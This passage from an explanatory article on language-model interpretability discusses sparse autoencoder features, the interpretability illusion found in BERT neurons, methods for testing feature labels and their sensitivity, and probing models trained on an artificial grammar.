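The SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude's, so it is unclear whether a concept's rarity in one or the other explains a missing feature. Claude may have no distinct representation of the concept, or the concept may have appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn a feature for it. The boroughs suggest the second explanation, because Claude had learned all of them. An SAE can also represent New York City without a dedicated feature, by combining a feature for large cities that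 aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. A researcher could separate the explanations by training another SAE on the same model, with text that mentions the rare elements more often. If features for those elements then appeared, their absence would have been due to the first SAE. This test would take far less compute than retraining the language model.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar failure with images. An SAE had no good feature for birds with purple underparts, which are very rare in the paper's photographs. The paper also found that even an untrained SAE matched human labels better as its number of features grew from 128 to 4,096. As with Nguyen's n-gram rules, more candidates make an accidental match more likely. A claim that larger SAEs capture rarer concepts therefore requires comparison with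 an untrained SAE of the same size.

### One neuron, several meanings

The other use of corpora starts from the unit and looks for its meaning in examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ones that most strongly activated single neurons in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences had clear themes:

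| Collection | Theme of the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | What a particular song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia, used for question answering | Events, with the date at the start |
| Novels | Somebody taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase |

A researcher with only the Quora questions would have called this a neuron for songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. The neurons they examined averaged 2.5 distinct themes across the collections.

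Pairs of annotators looked for a theme in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that activated a neuron or direction most strongly. Both annotators found a theme for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences, so they were not just imagining the themes. But they also both found one for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. The likelihood ratio between "this neuron has a special meaning" and "this neuron is like any random direction" is therefore close to 1, so finding a theme in a neuron's top sentences is almost no evidence for either hypothesis.

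The illusion arises mainly from the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar vectors, so those furthest in any direction often come from the same cluster and share a topic. The four collections occupy different regions, so the furthest cluster in one need not resemble the furthest cluster in another. Unusual sentences also contribute. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest made up 48% of the top examples, and one question about a rap lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers excluded these outliers.

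Some patterns did hold in all four collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the groups. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent, so some neurons do track particular words throughout. Still, fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one collection held in all the others.

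*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that promote one particular next token, using top examples from at least two parts of the Pile for each neuron. This makes it less likely that the examples merely share a topic, although the paper leaves weaker activations for later work.

### Checking a label

Looking at a feature's weaker activations can change its interpretation. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about the research, objects to naming the feature after the bridge because most of the text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge. Anthropic's researchers pay more attention to strong activations because these affect the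 model's output most. The name is reasonable for predicting what the feature does when it is strongly active, but a monitoring system that treated every activation as a mention of the bridge would usually be wrong.

Researchers can also test a label by writing new text that should or should not activate the unit if the label is correct. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that responded to a misspelled variable in Python code. The right label could have been "typing errors", "errors in Python" or "errors in code". The feature also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to typing errors in English prose. It responded to code that divides by zero too, which contains no typing error. Of the three labels, only "errors in code" fitted all of these results.

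Even that label describes only what activates the feature. To see what the feature does, the researchers changed its value while the model was running. When they raised it on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. This is much stronger evidence of what the feature does than any number of examples, since a feature could respond to errors without influencing what the model writes next. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, accordingly ranks tests that check a description against the model's output as the most rigorous.

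Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions and test them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that different tests catch different errors. In one test, a second model writes new text from the description. A description that is too broad does badly here, because much of the new text won't activate the feature. Another test has the second model recognise known examples, which catches descriptions that are too narrow. For the bridge feature, "famous places" might fail the first test and "the Golden Gate Bridge at sunset" might fail the second.

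*SAGE* (2025) combines the two kinds of test. A new sentence counts as a success if it reaches half of the feature's highest activation, and a model must also predict the activation of each token in unused examples with high, medium and low activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests the effect on output. A judge reads three sets of text and picks the one that fits the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. One set was written while the feature was turned up, and the other two were written while random features were turned up.

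### How well features and descriptions pass

Anthropic's researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that automatic descriptions predicted activations on held-out text much better for the features than for the neurons. But a feature can pass such a test and still fail to activate on much of the text its label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it.

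In a sparse autoencoder with a million features, trained on Gemma 2, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages don't explain these failures, since human annotators judged 79% of the passages that got no response to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

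About 6% of the apparently clear features missed at least half the text they should have responded to. The true share may well be higher, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that were common enough and still responded to shortened passages, which excluded 79% of the features in that SAE. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature activates instead. Counting the mathematics feature's activations would then underestimate how much mathematics a corpus contains.

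Automatic descriptions also add errors. When Tian and colleagues included them along with the examples, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

None of these results rules out Bolukbasi and colleagues' illusion. Tian and colleagues' new passages imitate examples from one corpus, so a feature that responds to songs in that corpus and to dates in another would still pass their test. Detecting such a feature requires text from another corpus.

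### A language with a known grammar

When a method fails to find parts of speech in a language model, the method may have missed them, or the model may not have learned them. We don't fully know the rules behind natural text, so we can't check the result against them. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) made this check possible by training models on an artificial language whose rules they knew.

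The language comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each. One rule might turn a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another might turn a noun into "dog". The researchers extracted about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. They divided 96 grammatical categories into 718 finer ones so that the grammar could partly capture which words tend to appear together. They then generated 7.5 million sentences. Some are nearly normal, such as "Her mouth wasn't very close", but others are not, such as "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king."

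Because the grammar assigns a true probability to every next word, the researchers could calculate the best score that any model could reach. They used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the actual words)

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The grammar's own perplexity was 183.1, and a small GPT-2 model reached 192.8. The model's log probabilities accounted for 97% of the variation in the true ones. A researcher using natural text could not have known that the model had so little left to learn.

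Jumelet and Zuidema then used a probe to predict each word's part of speech from its representation in a small DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. They trained the probe on some words and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising that "dog" is a noun. The probe was right about 90% of the time. Where the model's probabilities were further from the grammar's, the probe tended to give the correct part of speech a lower probability, with a rank correlation of −0.51. They conclude that a competent model must represent parts of speech.

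The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The probe also did better on words that were more probable under the grammar, with a correlation of 0.54, so predictable words may be easy for both the probe and the model. Although we know the grammar that produced the text and each word's part of speech, a model could come close to the right probabilities without using the grammar's categories. A better test would be to remove the information about parts of speech from the representations and check whether the predictions get worse.

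There is little reason to trust a method on English if it can't find categories that the model demonstrably needs in the simpler artificial language. A method that does find them may still fail on English, because the artificial grammar leaves out much of what connects words in real sentences. Models trained on the original book sentences predicted them far better, with a perplexity of 115.0 for GPT-2, despite having much less training text. Information about parts of speech also stayed strong up to the last layer in models trained on the artificial language, whereas in BERT the upper layers seem to encode more about meaning.

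Researchers could also use a known grammar to test labels for neurons and features. If a neuron's top examples suggest that it responds to past-tense verbs, they could check that label against the true category of every word in the corpus. They could then change the probabilities of the grammar's rules, generate a second corpus with different common topics and phrases, and see whether the same neuron in the same model still gets the same label.
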